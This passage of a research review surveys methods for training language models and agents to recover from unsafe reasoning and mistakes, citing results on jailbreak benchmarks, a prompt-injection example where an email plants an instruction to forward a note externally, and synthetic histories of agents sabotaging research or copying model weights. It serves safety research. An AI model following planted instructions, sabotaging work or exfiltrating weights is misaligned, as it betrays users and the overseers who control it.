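At the lowest share, with injection in 25 percent of the harmful requests, the model became much better at recovering from injected reasoning but no safer on disguised requests. When the share rose from 75 to 100 percent, the score with injected reasoning rose slightly while both scores on disguised requests fell. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model always given the start of its reasoning never learns to start safely on its own. A developer who tested only on injected histories would have chosen 100 percent, and would not have seen that the recovery learned at 25 percent failed to carry over to disguised requests.

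Longer openings generally helped up to 500 words. With 700-word openings, the model was less helpful on harmless requests, and some safety scores rose while others fell. Small differences are weak evidence here, because the WildJailbreak score without injection was 69.2 in this experiment and 63.4 in another.

That other experiment compared unsafe openings with safe ones for harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, the model trained with unsafe openings scored 89.5. The model trained with safe openings scored only 33.9, far below the 63.4 of the model trained without injection and not much above the 24.4 of the untrained model. A model that starts from good reasoning can earn the reward by following it, so it learns little about what to do without it.

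Training worked about as well whichever model wrote the unsafe openings. Qwen3-4B scored 90.7 on WildJailbreak after training on openings from a Qwen model and 89.9 after training on openings from a much smaller Llama model, compared with 80.7 without injection.

Peng and colleagues also trained the 8B model to backtrack. It scored 74.0 on WildJailbreak, close to the control. With injected reasoning it scored 67.5, well below the control's 79.2. Backtracking used supervised and preference training while the other models used reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show that continuing is better than restarting.

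### Starting from a correct partial solution

Training on safe openings helped the RECAP models very little, but in mathematics, training on good openings can help a lot. PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs* (January 2026), is for problems that a model almost never solves. Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems on which their Llama 8B model had failed in all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. From each solution they made three prefixes, cut at random between 40 and 80 percent of its length. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on the 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 originals.

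A prefix often contains a key step that the model would not have found by itself. On several of the problems, accuracy stayed near zero as the prefix got longer, then jumped once the prefix included that step.

PrefixRL computes no gradient on the prefix, because training on text that the model rarely writes harmed training. Imitating the solutions before reinforcement learning made the model's output much less varied, so it then explored little. Training on them during reinforcement learning required weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. Some of these weights were as small as 1 in 1,000, and the updates were noisy.

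With the same total compute, including the compute used to find the solutions, accuracy on the original problems ended 45 percentage points above the best alternative for Llama and 30 points above it for Qwen3-4B. On the 2025 AIME competition, which was not in the training data, Llama's accuracy rose from 38 to 61 percent. Prefixes from a Qwen model helped Llama about as much as its own did.

Separate experiments left the original problems, which have no prefix, out of training. Accuracy improved first at the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and finally with no prefix. When all the training prefixes were very long, improvement on the original problems took more training but still appeared after 800 steps. Improvement can carry over in this way because a network uses the same parameters in all states.

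When the context contained another problem and its solution, training on the new problem also improved the model on the earlier one, but only if the same approach worked for both.

### Why a harmful prefix is different

Helpful and harmful prefixes can both create the differences in reward that GRPO and DAPO need within a group of answers. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, and a model already answers 97 percent of harmful requests safely. About 61 percent of groups of 16 will then contain only safe answers and provide no training signal. An unsafe opening that lowers the success rate to 50 percent gives nearly every group both safe and unsafe answers. On a mathematics problem with a success rate near zero, almost every group consists of failures, and a helpful prefix raises the rate towards 50 percent. A safe opening for a request that the model usually handles safely moves the rate closer to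 100 percent, so even fewer groups contain both kinds of answer.

Helpful and harmful prefixes also call for opposite behaviour. After a correct partial solution, the model can succeed by continuing, and without the prefix it should ideally reach the same point itself. After a decision to delete the only backup, it has to reverse that decision, which it should never make without the prefix. Practice with helpful prefixes carries over by making the model reach such states more often, but reaching harmful states more often would be a failure.

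Practice may also make a model avoid an approach mentioned in the prefix, as Setlur and colleagues observed on one problem. More than half of the prefixes for that problem mentioned a theorem that was a poor route to the answer. The model at first used the theorem in nearly 90 percent of its continuations, but used it less and less as training went on. It came to use another approach more often, which it had used less than 2 percent of the time. Both shifts also appeared when the model worked on the problem from the beginning. A similar effect in the disk-cleaning example would lower the entry rate as well as improve recovery. But this was a single problem, and the prefixes came from solutions that eventually succeeded.

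### Does practice make the mistake more common?

The fifth prediction was that imitation with a loss on the whole history would make the mistake more common, but a loss starting after the prefix would not do so directly. Backtracking, RECAP and PrefixRL all leave the prefix out of supervised training or reinforcement learning, so they can't test the first part. The best evidence for that part is still the handover experiment by Lauffer and colleagues, where including the student's own turns in the loss removed almost all of the gain.

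Backtracking offers a partial test of the second part. Its preference training compares two answers that share the same unsafe opening, and depends on the difference between their log probabilities:

[log P(opening) + log P(reset and safe answer | opening)] − [log P(opening) + log P(rest of unsafe answer | opening)]

The two terms for the opening cancel, so this comparison doesn't directly make harmful openings more likely, though it could still do so indirectly. Zhang, Chi and colleagues later lowered the score of the reset marker so much that its odds fell by a factor of nearly 500 million. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers then about doubled, to roughly 3 percent, which is still below the 5.2 percent of the model that never learned to reset. If reset training had made harmful openings much more common, removing the resets should have pushed the rate above 5.2 percent. The test is not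 conclusive, because the model may still have reset sometimes.

RECAP's results also fit the prediction, since openly harmful requests without injected reasoning led to no more unsafe answers than in the control. But a model that entered unsafe states more often and always recovered could get the same score. None of these experiments counted how often a model entered an unsafe state on its own, so the second part of the prediction has only indirect support.

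### A wrong tool call in an agent's history

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, July 2026) trains agents that call tools, using recorded expert runs. At each step, the student proposes four actions, and the most likely one that differs from the expert's becomes the wrong answer in a preference pair. Some of the histories also contain an inserted mistake and its correction.

In one example, the agent has just looked up a customer and should next retrieve the customer's order. In the altered history, it first calls a product-search tool, which returns an error. The agent then notes that the call failed and retrieves the order. Only this last turn is a training target, so the agent isn't trained to make the wrong call.

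The original target is still correct because the inserted call only failed to find something. An inserted deletion would change the environment, so the expert's next recorded action might no longer make sense. This shortcut works for harmless mistakes but not for many of the hazards that matter most for safety.

Chen and Yuille measured the effect by removing parts of the training. The table gives accuracy on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, first in its usual form and then with changes such as renamed tools, missing descriptions and irrelevant extra tools. The full method also included training on the same actions written in different formats and with different tool names.

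| Training | Qwen3.5-2B: usual / changed | Gemma3-4B: usual / changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.9 / 85.5 | 76.5 / 72.8 |
| Without inserted mistakes | 89.2 / 78.5 | 76.1 / 65.3 |
| Without different formats and names | 88.5 / 75.3 | 75.8 / 61.2 |
| Without either | 88.0 / 76.6 | 74.4 / 64.0 |

Training on inserted mistakes made almost no difference on the usual test but added 7.0 and 7.5 points on the changed one. None of the changes to the test put a mistake in the agent's history, so the gain is in coping with unfamiliar tools and wording. The experiment doesn't show whether these agents became better at recovering from errors.

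The benefit may come from a wide enough mixture of contexts rather than from the mistakes themselves, since removing both kinds of variation did about as much damage as removing either one. Inserting harmless but irrelevant tool calls would have been a useful control, like the random words in the captioning experiment. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that their method trains only on states in the expert's runs and cannot discover the states that the student would reach in its own long runs.

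The seventh prediction was that even unrealistic histories would help somewhat, but less than mistakes resembling the agent's own. Agentic-DPO supports the first part, since training with an arbitrary wrong call improved performance on unrelated tests. RECAP shows that another model's mistakes can bring large gains in ordinary use, though its openings were fairly realistic, being fluent reasoning about the request at hand. RECAP leaves the second part open because none of its training runs used the policy's own unsafe reasoning, which Self-ReSET does use.

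## Do a model's own failures teach recovery better than injected ones?

RECAP trained models only on unsafe reasoning that other models wrote, so it doesn't show whether a model's own unsafe reasoning would have helped it more. Researchers have compared a model's own mistakes with fixed or injected ones in mathematics, safety training and document search.

### Corrections that worked only on old mistakes

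Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each math problem. After the first attempt, they told the model in a fixed message that its solution might contain an error, whether or not it did.

They first tried training the model to imitate recorded corrections from two datasets. One kept only cases where the model had successfully revised a wrong answer. The other paired a wrong solution with a correct one to the same problem. The table gives shares of all problems.

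| Training data | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus cases with two right attempts | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus cases with two right attempts | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

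Results improved almost entirely because the models changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of wrong answers they corrected rose by less than 1 percentage point at best, and the last model had learned only to repeat its first answer.

Kumar and colleagues also tested one model repeatedly during training on how well it corrected two sets of first attempts. The model had written one set before training began, and it wrote the other fresh for each test. It got steadily better at correcting the old attempts, even on problems outside the training data, but much worse at correcting its new ones. In VentureBeat's *DeepMind's SCoRe shows LLMs can use their internal knowledge*, Kumar explains that such a model may learn to fix the base model's mistakes without being able to detect its own. The mismatch arose only because the model had changed since it wrote the old attempts.

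Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, and the current model writes both attempts. The first stage rewards correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the base model's. This stops the model from improving its first answer and repeating it instead of learning to correct it. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement between them. The change in accuracy from first to second attempt was 15.6 percentage points better than the base model's in mathematics and 9.1 points better in coding. The base model's accuracy in mathematics fell by 11.2 points when it revised its answers, so SCoRe's second attempts there were about 4 points more accurate than its first.

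SCoRe replaced both imitation with reinforcement learning and old attempts with new ones, so either change could explain its success. There is some evidence against imitation. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised training failed even when the injected errors covered the plausible mistakes a model might make. In a small pilot, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on corrections that a checker had confirmed. The models became better at predicting corrections to new problems, but when they had to continue from an error themselves, they did worse than models trained without the corrections.

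### Restarting from unsafe reasoning

Self-ReSET, the method by Zhang and colleagues, applies reinforcement learning to a model's own failures in safety. It works like this:

1. The policy reasons about a request and answers it.
2. A guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels every token of the reasoning as safe, controversial or unsafe, based on the text up to that point. Two consecutive tokens with a label other than "safe" count as a failure.
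3. The procedure cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token and stores the request and the prefix in a buffer with room for 256 entries. When the buffer is full, the oldest entry goes.
4. Training takes its starting points from the buffer, and uses ordinary requests only when the buffer is empty.
5. The policy writes 16 continuations from each starting point. A continuation earns a reward of 1 if it ends in a safe answer, which for a harmless request must also be a helpful one, and 0 otherwise. The loss covers only the new text.

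Runs that start from the buffer never go back into it, so a failed recovery doesn't become the start of another exercise.

The guard model's errors affect what the policy practises. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 2,935 prefixes, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. Of the prefixes it flagged, 94.2 percent were unsafe, but it missed 904 unsafe prefixes, about 35 percent of all the unsafe ones. Many of those it missed were probably borderline, so the buffer contains mostly the more obvious failures.

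They trained three models on 3,000 undisguised requests, half of them harmful. For comparison, they also trained the same models with the same reinforcement learning algorithm but no prefixes, and with their reimplementation of RECAP. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to disguised harmful requests, with no reasoning injected during testing.

| Test and model | Plain reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
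|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, Qwen 7B | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| WildJailbreak, Llama 8B | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| WildJailbreak, Qwen3-8B | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| FORTRESS, Qwen 7B | 66.4 | 69.5 | 82.4 |
| FORTRESS, Llama 8B | 74.2 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| FORTRESS, Qwen3-8B | 62.7 | 62.5 | 77.2 |

Self-ReSET did best in every row, though its lead of 1.6 points for Llama 8B on WildJailbreak is too small to mean much with 250 requests. All three models still helped with at least 96 percent of harmless requests, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more. On one test of openly harmful requests, the 7B Qwen model was slightly less safe with Self-ReSET (85.1 percent) than with either alternative.

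Zhang and colleagues also measured recovery without injection, as the share of runs with flagged reasoning that still ended in a safe answer. Self-ReSET had a substantially higher rate than the other methods for all three models. However, the flagged runs differed between methods, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

Another test gave every version of a model the same unsafe reasoning to continue. The table shows the percentage of safe answers after the first 50 tokens of that reasoning and after all of it.

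| Training | Qwen 7B: 50 tokens / all | Llama 8B: 50 tokens / all | Qwen3-8B: 50 tokens / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 / 8.4 | 17.9 / 13.0 | 7.5 / 2.8 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 31.3 / 11.5 | 52.8 / 22.0 | 56.6 / 40.6 |
| RECAP | 38.9 / 14.5 | 72.4 / 40.7 | 60.4 / 40.6 |
| Self-ReSET | 74.8 / 39.7 | 82.1 / 63.4 | 87.7 / 81.1 |

Recovery was harder after longer unsafe reasoning, but with Self-ReSET the strongest model lost only 6.6 points. The untrained models probably wrote the unsafe passages. For the 7B Qwen model, the percentages fit a set of 131 passages, which is close to the number of WildJailbreak requests the untrained model had failed on (about 130 of 250). The trained models were therefore recovering from reasoning that they might no longer produce.

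The hardest test used H-CoT, a set of attacks with reasoning that gradually makes a harmful request seem less serious. Self-ReSET's Qwen 7B and Llama 8B models answered safely in 23.5 and 37 percent of cases, compared with 2 and 10.5 percent for RECAP, but both still failed most of the time. Other people had built these attacks using DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so practice on a model's own failures also helped with injected text.

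### Differences other than authorship

Self-ReSET's lead over RECAP doesn't show that a model learns more from its own mistakes, because the methods differ in several other ways. Self-ReSET cuts the reasoning where it first becomes unsafe and renews its prefixes throughout training, while RECAP's prefixes have a set length and stay the same. Self-ReSET also returns to requests that the policy has just handled badly, whereas RECAP adds prefixes to half the requests regardless of how the policy does on them. Self-ReSET's extra practice on difficult requests might help even without prefixes.

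The reimplementation of RECAP partly tests whether it matters that the failures are the learner's own. It took all its unsafe openings from the untrained 7B Qwen model, so that model learned from its own early work, while the other two learners were given another model's. Even with its own openings, the 7B Qwen model did 16.4 points worse on WildJailbreak with RECAP than with Self-ReSET. RECAP beat plain reinforcement learning by 4.4 points for the 7B Qwen model and by 5.2 points for one of the other learners, but did 2.6 points worse for the third. If using the learner's own failures were decisive, the 7B Qwen model should have gained clearly more than the others.

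The amount of training doesn't explain Self-ReSET's lead either, since the two alternatives went through the requests six times and Self-ReSET only three. But Peng and colleagues measured a much larger benefit from RECAP in their own experiments, about 16 points for Llama 8B on WildJailbreak, so the reimplemented version may have performed worse than RECAP can.

How closely a mistake resembles a model's own writing may still affect how easily the model recovers from it. *SCOPE* (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model continue flawed solutions written by a weaker model. The 7-billion-parameter model recovered up to 19.4 percentage points more often from the solutions to which it assigned the highest probability than from those to which it assigned the lowest. However, the more probable solutions may also belong to easier problems, and this experiment didn't train the model to recover.

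To isolate authorship, researchers could keep Self-ReSET's cut, buffer and sampling but fill the buffer with the current failures of another model in training.

### A cleaner test in document search

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, controlled for more of these differences. Their learner is a small network that searches for documents. It faces the same problem as a language model because its earlier choices become part of its input. One test question is who voices the title character of the animated series that features Kuvira. The network has to find the pages on Kuvira, the series and its title character, in that order. It adds each page to its query before searching for the next, and a wrong page stays in the query until the end.

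Under teacher forcing, the query contains only correct pages. In use, 70 percent of the network's third-step queries contained a wrong page on questions that need four pages. When Qiu and colleagues deleted the wrong pages from such queries, the network's success rate at the next step rose from 20.8 to 32.1 percent.

The correct target for any history is the earliest required page that the network hasn't found yet. This is easy to compute and works like the dynamic oracle in parsing. In every version of the experiment, half the training histories contained only correct pages, and the other half differed between versions. The table shows how often the first five results included every required page.

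| Other half of the training histories | Complete evidence found |
|---|---|
| Correct pages only (teacher forcing) | 44.6% |
| Wrong pages inserted once | 47.9% |
| Wrong pages inserted anew in every round | 47.1% |
| A teacher-forced network's searches, sampled once | 48.4% |
| The same searches, sampled anew in every round | 47.0% |
| The current network's searches, renewed in every round | 50.5% |

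The inserted pages were plausible mistakes, drawn from the 100 that an untrained network ranked highest, and they matched the real searches in the number of wrong pages. They produced 3.3 of the 5.9 points gained by the best method, much as random words produced part of the benefit in the captioning result. Using real mistakes by a fixed network instead added only half a point. The remaining 2.1 points came from using the current network's mistakes, and drawing new samples of old mistakes didn't reproduce that gain.

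These differences are small, and each row comes from a single training run. Five other runs of the best method averaged 49.3 percent, so the run in the table was probably lucky, and the benefit of renewal may be closer to 1 point than 2. Renewal made a bigger difference on two harder sets of 300 questions, which all needed at least three pages and came with much larger collections to search. It raised the share of questions with complete evidence in the first ten results from 22.7 to 28.0 percent on one set and from 28.3 to 34.7 percent on the other.

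Qiu and colleagues also measured recovery directly by giving three networks the same saved histories. The table shows how often each network then found a required page.

| Wrong pages in the history | Teacher forcing | Searches sampled once | Searches renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.2% | 69.0% |
| One | 25.0% | 32.2% | 35.8% |
| Two or more | 14.5% | 25.1% | 29.2% |

Nearly all the improvement was in recovery. The saved histories came from the teacher-forced network, whose searches also supplied the training data for the network in the middle column. That network should have done best if only the match between training and test histories mattered. The network in the last column may have done better because it trained on the mistakes of several successive versions of itself, which probably varied more than the mistakes of one fixed network.

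Part of the gain also came from training the network to avoid different wrong pages depending on the history. When all histories of a question shared the same pool of wrong pages, the best method's advantage over teacher forcing fell from 5.9 to 3.8 points.

### Agents that repair their own runs

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) builds training data from agents' failed runs. In one example, a user asks the agent to copy a flight's arrival time from an email into a travel note. The email ends with a planted instruction to forward the note to an outside address, and the agent prepares to do so.

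Their method, FATE, scores each run for security, usefulness, needless refusal and valid use of tools. The agent then receives the task, its failed run and the scores, and writes eight corrected versions. FATE resets the environment, runs each version from the start and scores it the same way. It discards versions that are safe only because they refuse a legitimate task, and any that another version equals or beats on every score. The agent trains on the best of the rest, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and the process repeats with new failures.

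Yin and colleagues tested this on new tasks with planted instructions and on new harmful requests. These are the results for Qwen3-8B after two rounds:

| Training | Planted instructions followed | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| Imitation of the failed runs | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| The agent's own repairs, unchecked | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
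| Repairs by a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

Imitating the failed runs made the agent slightly worse, consistent with the prediction about loss on the prefix. Repairs by a stronger model worked almost as well as the agent's own, but leaving the agent's repairs unchecked lost much of the benefit. Who writes the correction therefore seems to matter less than whether it is checked. The failures in these comparisons were all the agent's own, so the experiment doesn't compare them with injected ones.

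FATE also doesn't teach an agent to recover partway through a task. The prompt includes a failed run to correct, but the corrected run starts in an untouched environment, so the agent learns to do the task properly from the beginning. This lowers its entry rate. The method depends on the agent's ability to write good repairs. FATE reduced the share of planted instructions that a 32-billion-parameter model followed from 68.4 to 38.4 percent, but the share for a 0.6-billion-parameter model fell only from 88.4 to 71.8 percent.

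*PivotOPD* (2026) does test recovery partway through, restarting agents eight times from each of 72 decisive mistakes. The untrained Qwen3-8B recovered in 8 percent of these runs, compared with 20 percent after ordinary on-policy distillation and 73 percent after the paper's full method. A version trained only to prevent such mistakes still recovered in 46 percent. Learning to avoid mistakes may therefore also teach an agent much of what it needs to recover from them.

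### Starting after the harm

BackBench, from *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026), has 50 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop, each starting after the damage has happened. The tasks cover lost or corrupted data, security problems, financial harm, disrupted services and deliberate misuse. The agent has either 15 or 50 steps. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company's public chat channel instead of a private one. To recover well, it should delete the message, check who still has access, post the file in the right place and tell the people affected.

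The instructions for planning a recovery tell the agent that it has caused harm, so BackBench doesn't test whether it would notice. The experiments also didn't train the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten recovery plans for each task, and a second model chose one. When the second model was a small one trained on 1,130 human comparisons, people preferred the resulting recovery to the agent's unaided one about 67 percent of the time. When it was a larger model following written criteria, they did so only 61 percent of the time.

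When a history starts after an irreversible act, scoring only the harm gives every run the same result. BackBench's human comparisons could supply a reward for these histories, since people can still tell a good response from a bad one, although they agreed only slightly more often than chance about which plan was better. They also tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones, and that preference might not be the best one to teach an agent that has, for example, just leaked employee records.

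### Coverage, renewal and irreversible acts

Prediction 1, that recovery carries over only as far as the training histories cover the agent's own, looks too simple. SCoRe's fine-tuned models fit the prediction, since they failed on new mistakes after learning to fix old ones. But the search network gained from inserted mistakes that no network had made, and it recovered best after training on a changing mixture of its own mistakes, not on the set that most closely matched the test. The two supervised studies also found that good coverage can't make up for a training method that doesn't teach the model to act on what it has learned.

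Prediction 3, that a fixed set of histories goes stale, has better support. The search experiment separated renewal from variety and found that renewal had a modest benefit. SCoRe's fine-tuned model got worse at correcting its new attempts while still getting better at correcting the old ones. Self-ReSET's results are consistent with the prediction, but its cut and its choice of requests could also explain them.

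None of these experiments tests prediction 4, that a history must stop before an irreversible act for practice to prevent the harm. FATE avoids the problem by resetting the environment, which can undo a simulated email but not a real one. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues accept that an agent may only be able to limit some damage, not undo it. A direct test would train one agent on histories that end just before a deletion and another on histories that end just after, then count how many databases each deletes in ordinary use.

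### When the agent almost never fails

Self-ReSET had plenty of failures to learn from. Before training, the 7B Qwen model gave unsafe answers to about 60 percent of openly harmful requests in one test. Three passes through 3,000 requests, with 16 answers to each, produce 144,000 runs. If the disk-cleaning agent decides to delete the only backup in 1 run in 500, that many runs contain about 288 such decisions, just enough to fill the buffer once. If training then makes the decision ten times rarer, another 144,000 runs contain about 29. The buffer would be empty most of the time, and the agent would train almost entirely on ordinary tasks. Agent runs also take much longer than chat answers. At ten minutes each, 144,000 runs take 24,000 hours of machine time.

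A method that learns from failures must also detect them. The guard model missed a third of the unsafe reasoning about harmful requests, even though such reasoning often contains alarming words. An agent that mistakes the only backup for clutter may write nothing alarming. With an injected history, the developer already knows where the hazard is. Injection can also cover hazards that the training environment would never produce, such as losing the only backup when every training machine has two copies.

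A developer could combine the two approaches by injecting the situation and leaving the mistake to the agent. The injected history would contain only sensible steps and stop when the agent has found the large archive but hasn't decided what to do with it. If the agent then chose deletion in 1 in 10 continuations, about 2,560 short runs would yield 256 mistakes of its own, compared with 128,000 full runs without injection. That would make it practical for the developer to collect new mistakes as the agent changes. The agent would still not have written the earlier steps, and it might learn to be careful only when it recognises that.

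## Can a model tell an injected history from its own, and what follows for training?

An agent that can recognise injected histories might learn to be careful only in those. If it can't, it may assume that an injected decision was sound because it appears in its history.

### Past actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A sequence model trained on the expert's games correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

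The model then plays by itself, with no information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, and this choice becomes part of its prefix. In the training data, box 1 always contained the prize when the expert opened it, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's choice didn't. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should treat its own past actions as *interventions*, which reveal nothing about the hidden facts behind them. Only the results of those actions are informative. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o its result, the two ways of reasoning are

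- action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were true.

Their second example is a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose a model pulls an arm at random and wins nothing. The probability that this is the best arm should fall from 20 to 8 percent, but if the model counts its own pull as evidence, the probability rises to 33 percent. In simulations by Ortega and colleagues, models that reasoned this way tended to repeat their earlier choices and often settled on the wrong arm.

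An injected decision can mislead an agent in the same way. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent starts with a 50 percent probability that the archive has a second copy. A careful expert would delete the archive in 90 percent of cases with a second copy and 1 percent of cases without one. If the agent treats the decision to delete as the expert's, the probability of a second copy rises to 99 percent. If a developer wrote the decision without regard to the facts, the probability should stay at 50 percent.

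The decision to delete the archive can also be evidence about who is acting. Suppose the history shows that no second copy exists, and 5 percent of such histories come from careless agents. Careless agents would decide to delete the archive half the time, and careful agents would do so 1 percent of the time. The decision then raises the probability that the agent is careless from 5 to 72 percent, and a careless agent would probably go ahead with the deletion. This may partly explain why errors in the context led to further errors in Sinha and colleagues' adding task.

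Ortega and colleagues point out that the first kind of mistake matters less when the history already reveals the hidden fact. Reinforcement learning may also reduce this mistake, because a policy that relies too heavily on its own guesses receives less reward.

Their remedy resembles DAgger, with an expert who knows the hidden fact. DAgger becomes less useful as the learner gets better at matching the expert, but this bias remains no matter how much ordinary demonstration data the learner has, because the expert knows something the learner can't see.

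Paired histories that differ only in whether a second copy exists, as in prediction 2, could have the same benefit, because the agent then can't infer from the decision to delete whether there is a copy. But if every injected decision is wrong, the agent can learn to treat a decision to delete as a sign of danger.

### Detection and resistance

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when someone has inserted text into their side of a conversation. They used trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, because a model may reject harmful text simply for being harmful. They wrote 1,527 questions in seven wordings each and, for each model, kept only those it answered the same way all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

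They inserted three kinds of text:

- the beginning of the model's reasoning, cut off in mid-sentence
- roughly the first 25 words of its answer, also cut off
- a complete earlier answer, after which the user asks for a final choice

*Detection* means correctly saying that a prefix was injected. It was measured by asking the model afterwards whether all its earlier text was its own. *Resistance* means departing from the course the prefix sets, which here meant not settling on the option the injected text favoured.

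In the main tests, the model under test had written the injected text itself, after being told to argue for a given option. Conversations without injected text served as a control for false alarms, and another control used injected text that argued for the model's usual choice. A separate model checked that each injected text favored the intended option.

When the injected reasoning argued against its usual choice, Opus 4.5 had a balanced detection accuracy of 67.6 percent, averaged over its success rates on injected and untampered conversations. Guessing would score 50 percent. Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms, so it caught only about 35 percent of the injected reasoning. It also caught about 35 percent of injected answer openings, but only 9 percent of injected earlier answers. It resisted the injected reasoning in 48.6 percent of cases.

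Detection and resistance often occurred separately. Opus 4.5 flagged 28 percent of the injected answer openings but went along with them anyway. With injected reasoning, it resisted without flagging anything in 25 percent of cases. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When Opus 4.5 could reason before giving its verdict, its balanced accuracy on injected reasoning rose to 96 percent. When the question didn't mention tampering, accuracy was lower than with the standard question. The main figures therefore understate what the model can detect when prompted, but they don't show that it would notice without being asked.

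### Style and preference

To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had other models rewrite the injected texts without changing their arguments. The table shows how much two changes multiplied the odds of detection and resistance. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 4.7 would raise a 10 percent chance to 34 percent.

| Model | Detection: another model's style | Detection: opposite preference | Resistance: another model's style | Resistance: opposite preference |
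|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

For the Claude models, style mainly affected detection, while preference mainly affected resistance. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also resisted text that went against its preferences, but it was no better at detecting an injection written in another model's style. The effect of style on Opus 4.5's resistance almost disappeared in a second analysis that allowed for differences between questions.

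Some models that seemed unable to detect injected text could do so when the difference in style was larger. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google, flagged 1 percent of texts rewritten in capital letters but 96 percent of those rewritten in internet baby talk.

When Opus 4.5 explained its verdicts on injected reasoning, it nearly always mentioned the visible tag around it. But the untampered examples in the paper have the same tag, so the tag can't fully explain the verdicts. For injected answer openings, Opus 4.5 mentioned an unfamiliar voice in 77 percent of cases. A model's stated reasons may differ from the causes of its verdict, so the rewriting experiment is better evidence about style.

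Wang and colleagues also asked about ethics and behaviour such as power-seeking. Opus 4.5's resistance to injected reasoning rose from about 49 to 87 percent, while its balanced detection accuracy fell from 67 to 53 percent. When it openly objected, it blamed the question or described the earlier text as its own mistake. An agent may therefore be able to recover from an injected error without recognising that someone else wrote it.

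### Histories of misaligned agents

In a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic histories of agents doing serious harm, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights without permission. They cut each history off partway through the harmful behaviour, had a model continue it, and then asked the model whether the earlier messages were its own. Opus 4.5 answered no for 88 percent of the histories.

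This test had no control, because the researchers had no comparable histories in which Opus 4.5 itself had caused such harm. A model that disowned every harmful action, including its own, would also score well.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models whether they had meant to give answers that began with injected harmful text. On average, the models said yes about 25 percent of the time. When the researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with refusing harmful requests in six of the models, those models' answers about injected and ordinary text became almost the same. Much of the models' apparent recognition of injected text therefore depended on the refusal signal, although suppressing random signals also reduced it in some models.

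Wang and colleagues could include a control for harmless agent histories, because the models had produced some of those histories themselves. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 distinguished its own coding runs from those of other companies' models with 80 percent balanced accuracy. When the question didn't mention insertion, it scored 54 percent. It was also close to chance on ordinary chats. Under the first wording, GPT-5.2 instead did better on chats (74 percent) than on coding runs (41 percent).

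Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful runs. In a poorly balanced test, a model with either habit could appear to recognise its own work.

Formatting also affected the results. When the evaluation software reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, it added tags that appeared in the raw request but not in the transcript viewer people used. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence of tampering. Leaving them in changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 9 points in the opposite direction on coding runs.

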